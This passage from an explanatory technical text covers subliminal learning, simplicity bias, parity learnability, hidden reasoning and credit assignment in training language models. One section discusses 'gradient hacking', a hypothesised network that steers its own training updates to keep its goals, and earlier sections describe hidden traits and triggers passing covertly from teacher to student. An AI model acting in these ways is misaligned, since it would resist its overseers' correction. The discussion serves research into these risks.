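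Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, tested this with a network that had one hidden layer:

| Student | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same starting weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different starting weights | 9.52% |
| Same start, training only the extra outputs' own weights | 8.37% |
| Same start, training only the layers shared by all outputs | 73.11% |

The ability therefore passes through the hidden layer that the digit outputs and the extra outputs share.

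Real training takes many steps, which the theorem doesn't cover. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated the digit experiment 100 times with different random seeds, and the students' accuracy averaged 55.28%. On about 78% of steps, the student's gradient pointed slightly towards better digit classification, though its average cosine with the digit-classification gradient was only 0.0075. Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of each step that helped with digits. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the students matched the extra outputs just as well as before, so a low training loss didn't show whether a student could recognise digits.

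The evidence from language models is mixed. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, link the effect to LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on a setting called the rank. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals at rank 32 but only 10.3% at rank 512, close to the untrained student's 8.9%. The effect also largely disappeared when the instructions at the start of the prompt differed from those in training, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports transfer when all the weights are trained, as do Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, so LoRA isn't essential.

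A teacher model and its student don't need a shared starting point for a preference to pass between them. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that they do, because they must link the same biases to the same shifts in output. Tang and colleagues nevertheless found some transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and even architectures, though it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

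Students can pick up skills as well as preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher's was 95.2%. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with male names. These students started from the same base model as their teachers, and the size of the effect depended heavily on the training method.

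### What breaks the tie

When several solutions have equal loss, something other than the loss determines which one training reaches. In the unit with two matching inputs, the starting weights determine how the total weight is split between them. Weight decay overrides the starting weights because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is smallest when the split is even. A penalty on the weights' absolute sizes is the same for (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), since both add up to 1.

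Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on solutions that the network can learn or express easily. Which solutions are easy may depend on details unrelated to the task. For example, if the second input is recorded on a scale twice as large, its weight gets twice the gradient. Training from (0, 0) then ends at (0.2, 0.4), and the second input supplies 80% of the output. With Adam, both weights end at one third, and the second input supplies two thirds of the output. Neither result is evidence of which input is the right one to use.

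Architecture had a similar influence on modular addition. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of the attention mechanism from full to none. Stronger attention favoured the Clock pattern and weaker attention the Pizza pattern, with a fairly sharp boundary that moved as the networks got wider. But the boundary predicts little about networks that don't arrange the numbers in circles, and most didn't. Among networks with perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% of one-layer networks and between 6% and 12% of deeper ones used circles.

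The order of the examples does not affect the unit with two matching inputs, because every example changes both weights equally, but order seems to matter in larger networks. When Tang and colleagues paired Pythia models that had the same starting weights but had seen the data in a different order, the median gain fell from 35.3 to 6.0 points. This suggests, indirectly, that the order had changed the models' internals. In Pythia, sharing the starting weights helped transfer more than sharing the data order, but in the OLMo models, sharing the training text helped more than sharing the starting weights. Researchers can predict the outcome in a two-weight example, but for larger networks they have mostly had to train many and examine the results.

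### How an overseer can notice

The most direct test uses inputs for which the correlated features predict different answers. D'Amour and colleagues describe three versions: comparing performance across subgroups, testing on data that differ from the training data in a chosen way, and changing one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. The hiring audits with matched applications used the third version. All three require someone to suspect a particular feature.

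Comparing random seeds requires less foresight. A developer trains the same network several times, changing only the seed, and runs the copies on the same difficult tests. If they do equally well on ordinary data but differ on these tests, the training data don't determine how the network should behave on the tests. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every copy may have the same bias. For example, when the second input has the larger scale, every run that starts near (0, 0) relies mainly on that input.

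Ablation can reveal the difference on ordinary inputs. When both inputs are 1, removing the first input lowers the output by 0.5 in one of the trained units and by 0.9 in the other, although their predictions were identical. Networks like the two that draw the skull agree on every input, so only a test that changes or inspects their internals can tell them apart.

Subliminal learning requires a different comparison, since the training data may look harmless and the developer may not know which trait to look for. Dubiński and colleagues trained a control student on the original model's answers to the same prompts. The original model had no extra training in counting letters. The control's accuracy was 26.6%, about the same as before training, so the other students' improvement must have come from the teacher.

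## Hidden steps that outcome training fails to teach

Training on outputs sometimes never finds a particular hidden step that the network needs, even though learning it would greatly lower the loss. The gradient can be exact and reach every weight while carrying almost no information about which step to learn. Parity problems are the clearest example, because a short calculation shows how little information the gradient carries.

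### Why the gradient hardly depends on the target

Exclusive-or is the parity of two bits. In the general problem, someone picks a secret subset of d input bits. The label is +1 if an even number of the bits in the subset are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. The network gets random inputs with their labels and has to learn to predict the label of any new input. Each bit is either in the subset or not, so there are 2ᵈ possible targets. For two bits there are four:

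| Secret subset | Input 00 | Input 01 | Input 10 | Input 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither bit | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| First bit | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second bit | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both bits | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Any two rows agree on two inputs and disagree on two, so their product averages zero, which means the two functions are orthogonal. The same holds for any number of bits, because multiplying two different parities gives the parity of the bits that belong to exactly one of the two subsets. Flipping any one of those bits flips the sign of the product, so the product is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half.

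Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, used this fact to limit how much a gradient can reveal about the target. Let p be the network's output, h the target parity, and g the rate at which the output changes with some weight w. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over all inputs, then

∂E/∂w = average of (p g) − average of (h g)

The first term is the same for every possible target, so only the second can help to identify the right one. Because the parities are orthogonal and each has an average square of 1, they behave like perpendicular axes, and the average of h g is the length of g along the axis h. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared lengths along all the axes can't add up to more than the squared length of g:

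Σₕ (average of h g)² ≤ average of g²

Dividing by the number of parities shows that the squared signal, averaged over the possible targets, is at most 1/2ᵈ of the average of g². Summing over all the weights gives the same bound for the whole gradient. At d = 30, this fraction is about one billionth.

The typical size of the signal is the square root of this, or about 1/33,000. Training estimates the gradient from a sample of examples, and the squared noise in an average over B examples is roughly the average of g² divided by B. It would therefore take about a billion examples to bring the noise down to the level of the signal.

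This limit applies to every architecture, however deep or wide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 ReLUs per input bit, which is enough to represent any parity. With inputs of around 30 bits, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

The data do contain the answer, because each labelled example is an equation about which bits are in the subset, and 30 independent equations determine it. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) notes that Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, needs a number of examples proportional to the number of bits, d, and a number of steps proportional to d³, which is 27,000 for 30 bits. Gaussian elimination combines examples with each other, whereas a gradient only averages over them.

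The theorem doesn't prove that every kind of gradient training must fail. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) adds that the negative result covers only full gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity efficiently from complex, specially constructed starting weights. In these experiments, however, networks that started from ordinary random weights haven't learned parity efficiently.

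### Turning parity into two-bit steps

Suppose the secret subset consists of bits 2, 5, 6 and 9, and on some input their values are 1, 0, 1 and 1. The running parity is 1 when the total so far is odd and 0 when it is even, so its values after each bit are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each running parity after the first depends only on the previous parity and the next bit in the subset.

If the training data include a label for every running parity, and the network receives the correct earlier ones as inputs, each step is an exclusive-or of two available values. Thirty values form 435 possible pairs, so the upper limit on the squared signal rises from one billionth to 1/435. Learning the step no longer looks hopeless, though an upper limit can't guarantee that the network will learn it.

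Wies and colleagues proved that labels of this kind let a simple recurrent network (one that reads its input one item at a time) learn parity in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of bits, instead of exponentially. They arranged the labeled steps as a tree, which first combines the subset's bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on.

The method uses teacher forcing, which means the network gets the correct earlier steps during training but uses its own at test time, so mistakes can spread from one step to the next. The final error rate is still no more than the sum of the error rates for the separate steps. A 32-bit input with a secret subset of 16 bits requires 15 steps, so an error rate of 0.1% per step produces a final error rate of at most 1.5%.

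Wies and colleagues also tested transformers the size of the language model BERT-base on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. A model trained with labels for the intermediate steps learned 32-bit parity easily, while one trained without them had learned nothing about the task after more than two million training steps.

Wies and colleagues extended the theorem to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. They did this by writing the function as a circuit of simple logic gates and labelling the output of every gate. Few real tasks come with a label for every step, and Wies and colleagues left open whether a few labelled steps would give a similar advantage.

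Step labels can still fail if the network has to build on its own mistakes. Kim and Suzuki trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 inputs of 64 bits and compared four kinds of training. When the answer depended on a secret subset of 32 bits, a network given labels only for the final answer stalled almost immediately, with outputs near zero. A second network was given labels for every step but generated its own earlier steps during training. Its loss on the steps fell substantially, but its final answers never improved, because the last step in the tree is useless until every step below it is right. Its training eventually became unstable.

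The other two networks solved the problem. One used teacher forcing. The second generated its own steps, but a filter set all later steps to zero until the current level produced informative outputs. The network therefore learned one level at a time, and its loss fell in stages.

Kim and Suzuki also proved that a single gradient update can be enough with teacher forcing, but they built much of the solution into the network. A fixed function already turned the average of two values into their parity, so the network only had to learn which two positions to combine. The result explains why step labels strengthen the signal, but it doesn't predict how fast an ordinary language model would learn.

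### When hints help with images

Even a short chain of hidden steps can be too hard to learn from the outcome. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network a few small images, each of a straight line that sloped up or down. The label was the parity of the slopes. Training on this label worked for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When the network also got a label for each slope, 2,500 training steps were enough.

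Suppose the part of the network that recognises slopes starts with a correlation of only 0.1 with the right answer. Because the label depends on all the images together, the training signal for recognising the slope in one image is multiplied by about 0.1 for each of the other images. With three images, about 1% of the signal is left. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a similar exponential decline in a simplified version of the task, and they argue that this lack of information, rather than local minima, explains the failure.

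An earlier experiment had suggested that hints were indispensable for some tasks. Gülçehre and Bengio (2016), in *Knowledge Matters*, made images containing three Pentomino shapes (figures built from five squares), each rotated and scaled at random. The task was to tell whether all three were the same shape. They divided each image into 64 patches, and the hints labelled the shape in each patch, or marked the patch as empty. The same architecture had these test errors with and without hints:

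| Training images | With hints | Without hints |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 30.7% | 48.6% |
| 40,000 | 3.1% | 36.0% |
| 80,000 | 0.01% | 12.4% |

Without hints, the network made no errors on its training images at any of the three sizes. Unlike in the parity experiments, the final labels were informative enough to fit the training set, but the network didn't learn a rule that worked on new images. The network with hints also had far more information to learn from, since it got 64 labels for each image instead of one.

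Later work showed that the hints weren't essential. Ramapuram and Webb (2018), in *A New Benchmark and Progress Toward Improved Weakly Supervised Learning*, reduced the error to 1% on the 80,000-image set with a generic network that had 98.5% fewer parameters. They used newer techniques, including the Adam optimiser and batch normalisation. They solved the task completely with 486,000 training images. A reproduction of the original network also made progress when trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data.

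Ramapuram and Webb then designed a harder task, in which a network has to tell whether eight symbols of four types can all be matched in identical pairs. No run of a standard architecture exceeded 92% accuracy after 100 million examples. Another network reached 100%. It measures how strongly each location in the image matches a set of learned types, then adds up the results over the whole image. It got no labels for individual symbols, so an architecture suited to counting made hints unnecessary. A failure to learn a hidden step is therefore evidence only about a particular combination of task, architecture and training method, unless a theorem like the one for parity applies.

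### How many examples visible steps save

The parity theorem concerns computation. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) instead studies how many examples a learner needs if it has unlimited time to search for a rule that fits them. The model being learned applies the same next-token rule T times and gives the last token as its answer. The learner gets either the whole chain or only the prompt and the answer.

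The number of examples depends on how flexible the possible rules are. A common measure is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination of yes and no. For a VC dimension of D, and ignoring factors for the desired accuracy, Joshi and colleagues found that the learner needs at most about

D × T examples with hidden steps, and D × log T examples with visible steps

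For some sets of rules, the first figure can't be improved much. With D = 100 and T = 1,000, there are rules for which any learner given only answers, and fewer than 50,000 examples of them, has at least an 80% chance of getting at least a quarter of inputs wrong. With visible chains, the corresponding figure is on the order of 1,000 examples, because each chain shows 1,000 applications of the same rule, while an answer shows only their combined effect.

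Showing a learner the intermediate steps doesn't always reduce the number of examples it needs. If there are finitely many possible rules, the required number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, whether or not the steps are visible. For example, by Joshi and colleagues' formula, about 480 labelled answers are enough to learn a 30-bit parity with 90% accuracy and 95% confidence, provided the learner can search through all of the roughly one billion candidates. Labelling the running parities as well mainly saves computation.

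Joshi and colleagues proved a general version of this. If a computer can efficiently find a next-token rule that fits a set of examples, it can also learn efficiently from visible chains. There is no such guarantee when the steps are hidden. Both results assume that the chains are correct and that one of the candidate rules fits them perfectly. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a newer result for visible chains that removes the explicit dependence on their length but increases the factor for the complexity of the rules.

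### Hints that miss the difficult step

Adding step labels to the loss doesn't ensure that a network learns the steps. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (2026) trained a network on both the output and the intermediate states of a sorting procedure. Over 1,000 training steps, the output loss fell quickly, but the loss on the intermediate states hardly changed and the network still predicted them inaccurately. It had learned to fit the output without learning the steps. Reporting the two losses separately makes this easy to notice, whereas their total would have shown only an improvement.

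When a language model learns from rewards for its answers, it usually writes several answers to each question, and training strengthens those that scored above average. If every answer is wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the question. A hint that gives part of the solution can produce some correct answers to learn from, but the hint can cover the wrong part of the problem.

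*Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) illustrates this with a problem whose fourth step is the critical one. When the model was given the first half of the solution, which didn't include that step, its success rate over 16 attempts was 6.2%. Hints that always included the fourth step raised it to 43.8%. This is a single case, but it fits the parity results, in which labels help by supplying the step that the model can't learn from the outcome. In mathematics, developers judge steps that the model writes for itself, which raises further problems.

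### Reasoning that language models don't write down

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence before it produces a token. Writing a chain of thought gets around this limit because each token becomes an input to the next round of computation. It also produces written steps that trainers can label. If the model reasons without writing, the intermediate results exist only in its activations.

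In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested whether meaningless tokens could replace written reasoning. They trained a transformer with 34 million parameters to tell whether a list contained three items that added up to zero modulo 10. On lists of 12 items, the model got 66% right when it had to answer immediately and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer. The dots gave the model extra positions at which to compute in parallel.

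The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written intermediate steps that it could compute independently of each other. Chains in which each step depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use the dots. The network had the capacity for the useful hidden computation, but it needed dense supervision to learn it.

Two-hop questions test whether a model can combine two facts in its hidden reasoning. To answer "Where was the author of this book born?", a model has to identify the author and then recall the author's birthplace. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, so the models could not have already memorised the combined answers. When the two facts came from separate documents, the models could combine them in a written chain of thought but did no better than chance without one.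 They succeeded without a chain of thought when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. In a later version of the work, models could also combine one invented fact with one they already knew from their original training.

The model had learned each invented fact separately, but no training example required it to pass the result of one lookup to another, so the loss could reach its minimum without that connection. This differs from parity, where every example depends on the missing steps but the signal is too weak for the model to learn them.

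Newer models do better on facts that they learned in their original training. In January 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported tests of two-hop and three-hop questions that models had to answer immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, got about 10% of the two-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60% of the two-hop and 34% of the three-hop questions right when the numbers from 1 to 300 were placed after the question as filler. Without the filler, it got 46% and 18%. So the failure on invented facts doesn't show that language models can't do hidden multi-step reasoning. Greenblatt's results don't show how the newer models learned to do this, since their training data and methods are not public.

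Another approach is to train the hidden steps deliberately. Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes the model's final hidden activation at one position and feeds it back as the next input, instead of converting it into a word. The process is differentiable, so backpropagation can compute an exact gradient for every hidden step.

That signal wasn't enough by itself. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared several kinds of training:

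| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer only, with no reasoning | 16.5% |
| Coconut, with hidden steps from the start | 14.4% |
| Coconut, replacing written steps gradually | 34.1% |
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% |

The version that worked began with full written solutions and replaced the written steps with hidden ones in stages. Without these stages, the hidden steps gave no benefit over answering directly.

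SIM-CoT, a method from 2025, adds a label for each hidden step. During training, a second model tries to reconstruct the corresponding written step from each hidden activation, and its errors provide a learning signal for that activation. This second model is discarded after training. In the SIM-CoT experiments, when individual steps had too little supervision, adding more hidden steps could make training collapse because the activations became nearly identical. On GPT-2, the method raised Coconut's accuracy by 8.2 percentage points and slightly outperformed written chains of thought. It saves computation when the model is in use, but training still requires step labels from written solutions.

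### Could a component keep the signal away from itself?

In all these cases, the task or the data makes the signal weak. Building on work with colleagues about networks that pursue goals of their own, Evan Hubinger proposed a more worrying possibility in 2019, "gradient hacking", in which such a network preserves its goals by behaving during training in a way that steers its own updates.

Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that this would be extremely difficult. Gradient descent can change every parameter that the loss depends on, including those of any mechanism that might protect an unwanted component. It therefore doesn't have to detect the component or identify what it does.

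A component that raises the loss produces a gradient that weakens it. If a component has no effect on the loss, it produces no such gradient, but weight decay and changes made for other reasons can still erase it. If it lowers the loss, training preserves it but keeps adjusting it to lower the loss further. A component has no separate way to block an update, because the training program calculates the update outside the network.

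This is a strong argument against a component that simply blocks its own gradient, but it has limits. A parameter can affect the loss and still get a signal too small or uninformative to change it usefully. This happens with parity, when units are inactive, and when gradients vanish with depth. A component can also survive because training has settled in a local minimum, or because it does harm only on inputs outside the training data.

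The argument is weakest when a model's own behaviour determines its training data. A policy gradient can't reinforce a better action that the model never tries, even though every parameter is open to change. This can happen unintentionally, for example when all the model's answers to a hard question are wrong. A developer can test for this problem by supplying the missing action, perhaps in a worked example, and checking whether the model then learns it.

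## Crediting the steps of written reasoning

A language model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then get a single reward for its answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment in language models, reports that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Developers can give every token the same credit, estimate which steps raised the chance of a correct answer, or judge the steps directly.

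### One reward for the whole answer

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives every token in an answer the same credit. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as a cheaper alternative to PPO, which also has to train a critic. GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares them with each other. If Rᵢ is the reward for answer i, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

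Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. The policy gradient makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these advantages. Two arithmetic slips that happen to cancel in the right answer therefore both get 1.73, and nine good steps in a wrong answer get the same −0.58 as the one bad step.

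Equal credit can still discourage a bad step over many answers. Suppose half of the model's answers contain a certain slip, and 20% of those are right, compared with 60% of the rest. The average reward is 0.4. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the slip gets 0.6 when the answer is right and −0.4 when it is wrong, which averages −0.2. Because the credit varies between answers, it takes about 16 answers containing the slip for the average to be two standard errors below zero. A slip that never affects the answer gets an average credit of zero, so outcome rewards don't discourage it.

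If a model solves a problem only 5% of the time, about 81% of its groups of four answers will be entirely wrong, and it will learn nothing from them. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a common variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong answer.

The original version of GRPO also divides each answer's contribution by its length. It therefore penalizes each token of a 1,000-token wrong answer only a tenth as strongly as each token of a 100-token wrong answer. The same variant instead divides by the total length of all answers in the group, which gives every token equal weight.

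### Estimating the chance of success partway through

A more precise approach credits each step with the change it makes to the model's chance of success. The value of a partial answer, written V, is the average reward the model would get by continuing from that point. When the only reward comes at the end,

credit for a step = V(after the step) − V(before the step)

Here is how this might work for a solution that ends with the right answer:

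| Point in the solution | Chance of success | Credit for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.3 | |
| Step 1 restates the problem | 0.3 | 0 |
| Step 2 finds a useful substitution | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Step 3 makes an arithmetic slip | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Step 4 corrects the slip and finishes | 1 | 0.5 |

The credits add up to 0.7, which is the final reward minus the initial chance of success. GRPO would give the slip the same positive credit as the substitution, whereas this method gives it negative credit. But the credit measures how useful a step is to this model, not whether the step is correct. If the model always corrected the slip, its chance of success would stay at 0.9 and the slip would get zero credit.

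PPO's critic, also called a value network, estimates V. It is usually a copy of the language model that outputs a single number instead of scores for the next token. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested how accurately these networks estimate V on competition mathematics. To get accurate values for comparison, they had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial answer 256 times. They also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the value network rated the best one highest. For most of training, it did little better than chance. It also rated many hopeless partial answers as promising, and its errors grew as the reasoning went on.

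The standard check did not reveal this failure. The networks explained 70% to 90% of the variance in rewards, normally a sign of good training. A network can probably reach such a figure by separating easy questions from hard ones, even if it can't tell a good next step from a bad one.

Kazemnejad and colleagues introduced VinePPO, which estimates values without a value network. Because a language model can restart from any partial text, VinePPO has the model finish each partial answer nine times and uses the average reward as the value. It computes one credit for each reasoning step and applies it to all the tokens in that step. It uses the continuations only to estimate values and does not train on them.

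Nine continuations give only a rough estimate. When the true chance of success is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.17, and no number of successes out of nine gives an estimate within 0.05 of the true value. Yet 70% to 90% of VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05, while the value network's share rose gradually to only 65%. Most partial answers must therefore have had values near 0 or 1, where a few continuations are enough for an accurate estimate. This fits the paper's finding that most steps hardly change the chance of success.

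VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and several other methods on two mathematics datasets, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. It differed from PPO only in how it estimated values, so the comparison between those two is good evidence that better credit assignment helps. Its training steps took up to five times longer than PPO's with the small model and twice as long with the large one, but it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time with the small model and two thirds with the large one. Longer reasoning would require much more computation, since checking 100 points in one long answer would take 900 continuations, each possibly thousands of tokens long.

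### Step rewards from a model trained on outcomes

In 2024, Lifan Yuan and colleagues showed how to get step rewards without labelling steps or generating continuations. They trained a language model to judge answers, defining an answer's score as

β log (π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

where π is the probability that the judge gives the answer, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises the scores of right answers and lowers those of wrong ones. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, the score is a sum with one term for each token. That term serves as the token's reward.

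In the ideal case, these rewards track the chance of success. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are right, and the judge gives every right answer 1.8 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and every wrong answer 0.2 times. If 80% of the reference model's continuations succeed after the first step, the ratio of the judge's probability to the reference model's is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 1.48. If the next step reduces the chance of success to 25%, the ratio falls to 0.6. With β = 1, the rewards for the two steps are log 1.48 = 0.39 and log (0.6 / 1.48) = −0.90.

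A real judge trains on only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so the rewards are accurate only if its scores generalise to the rest. The rewards can also become less accurate as the main model's answers change. PRIME, a method that Ganqu Cui and colleagues published in 2025, therefore keeps training the judge on new answers. Cui and colleagues reported an average improvement of 15.1% on several reasoning benchmarks over the same model before reinforcement learning, though ordinary outcome rewards would have produced some of that gain.

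### Step credit that GRPO already contains

GRPO does distinguish between steps when several answers begin with the same tokens. In the group with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, suppose the right answer and two of the wrong ones share their first step. That step gets an advantage of 1.73 once and −0.58 twice, for an average of 0.19. This is the advantage the formula gives for a reward of 1/3, the fraction of answers with this opening that were right.

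Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that this equivalence holds in general, as long as all tokens have equal weight and training uses each batch for a single update. Using a model with 1.5 billion parameters, they also found that in 99.8% of groups of six answers, some answers shared a longer opening than the whole group did. But a group meets this condition even if only two answers share a few extra opening tokens. A step that appears in only one answer still gets that answer's full credit, and GRPO treats the same step in different words as a different step. The theorem describes a signal that GRPO has always used, so better credit assignment is still needed.

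The equivalence did reveal a flaw. Suppose three answers share an opening and receive rewards of 1, 0 and 0, while three other answers receive 0.5 each. The answers with the shared opening have an average reward of 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so training makes that opening less likely even though the best answer begins with it. The effect is also three times as strong because the opening appears in three answers.

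Sullivan and Koller divide each token's contribution by the number of answers that share it. This removes the threefold push but still makes the opening less likely. Across two small models and two training settings, the change raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks in three of the four comparisons. In one of those three, the model scored 55.8% with the change and 48.4% with ordinary GRPO, though ordinary GRPO had lowered that model's score from 51.8% before training.

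### When a log can't show whether a step helped

Restarting a model from a partial text is easy, but undoing an agent's actions is much harder. An agent is a model that acts over many turns, for example by running code or browsing the web. In one software-engineering setup Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. Of the 56 main credit-assignment methods Zhang found from January 2024 to July 2026, 31 were at least partly for agents and 21 were for reasoning.

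Zhang proves that a log of the text, actions and rewards may not determine even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the visible text is always the same, a hidden coin toss determines which of two actions the agent takes, and every attempt succeeds. Two different situations could produce this log:

| Hidden toss | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action, situation 1 | Reward for the other action, situation 2 |
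|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tails | B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In situation 1, action A would always succeed and action B would succeed half the time. In situation 2, the reverse is true. Since the log never records what the other action would have earned, a developer can't tell which situation is real by logging more attempts. The developer can find out by restoring the hidden state, trying both actions and running everything else under the same rules. Zhang proves that the average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect.

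This limit matters little for VinePPO on mathematics problems, because the partial text contains almost everything that affects how the model will continue. Feeding the text back in may not restore the model's computation exactly, which can add some noise. For an agent, however, the same text can accompany different files, web pages or server states.

Developers who can't restore the state can compare steps at which agents saw the same observation, although differences the observation doesn't show may distort the comparison. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this on simulated household tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The agent completed 84.6% of tasks with step credit alone, 85.9% with one credit for the whole attempt, and 93.1% with an equal mix. Giving step credit more weight when the model's response was more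 surprising raised the completion rate to 96.9%. The gain from mixing is large, but the last improvement amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks.

### Judging the steps themselves

Unlike these methods, process supervision checks whether each step is correct, usually by having people read solutions and mark the steps. Developers then train a process reward model to predict those marks for new solutions. The model can choose the best of many answers or supply a reward for each step during training. To choose among answers, developers commonly score each one by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps are correct. A solution with ten steps, each rated 0.98, scores 0.82, and lowering one rating to 0.3 reduces the score to 0.25.

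Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared outcome and process supervision on school mathematics problems in 2022. Both led to similar rates of wrong answers, and outcome supervision needed less labelling. But getting the reasoning right required either step labels or a reward model that imitated them. Their best results lowered the rate of wrong final answers to 12.7%, from a previous best of 16.8%. The share of correctly answered solutions that contained a reasoning error fell further, from 14.0% to 3.4%.

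In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found that step labels also improved answers on harder problems. They collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or neutral, and stopped at the first error. The researchers then used reward models to pick the best of many solutions to each test problem:

| How they chose the answer | Problems solved |
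|---|---|
| Most common answer | 69.6% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Process reward model | 78.2% |

The two reward models were trained on different data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment that controlled for the difference, process supervision still did better. But Lightman and colleagues tested only how well the reward models chose among finished solutions and did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions.

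*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the improvement over outcome supervision at about 8%, which matches the ratio of 78.2 to 72.4. It estimates that training the reward model used about 0.001% as much computation as the language model's original training. The main expense was probably the labellers' time.

### Automatic labels and their errors

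Math-Shepherd, which Peiyi Wang and colleagues introduced in late 2023, avoids human labelling by having a model continue from each step several times. It labels the step correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. Training with rewards based on these labels raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, an open model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on school mathematics and from 28.6% to 33.0% on competition problems.

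*AutoPSV* (2024) replaces the continuations with a verifier trained on final answers to predict success at each point in a solution. If the verifier's confidence falls by more than a set threshold after a step, the method marks that step as the first error. For example, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a relative change of −50%, which might exceed the threshold. This method takes much less computation, but its labels are only as reliable as the verifier's predictions for partial answers, and PPO's value networks made poor predictions of this kind.

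Both methods measure the chance of success and treat it as a measure of correctness. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the model succeeds from there only 10% of the time. If the method generates eight continuations and requires at least one success, it will label the step incorrect 43% of the time. A wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time has the same chance of success, so the method will label it correct 57% of the time. More continuations would only make the two steps more likely to get the same label, because the method cannot distinguish steps that have the same chance of success.

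*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), by Zhenru Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba, reports this problem in practice. Labels based on continuations generally produced worse process reward models than labels from people or from a language model that read the steps. Testing a process reward model by having it choose the best of many answers was also misleading. Models sometimes reached right answers through faulty reasoning, so a process reward model that tolerated such reasoning could still score well. The researchers got better results by keeping only the examples on which continuations and the language model's judgement agreed.

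### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step labels

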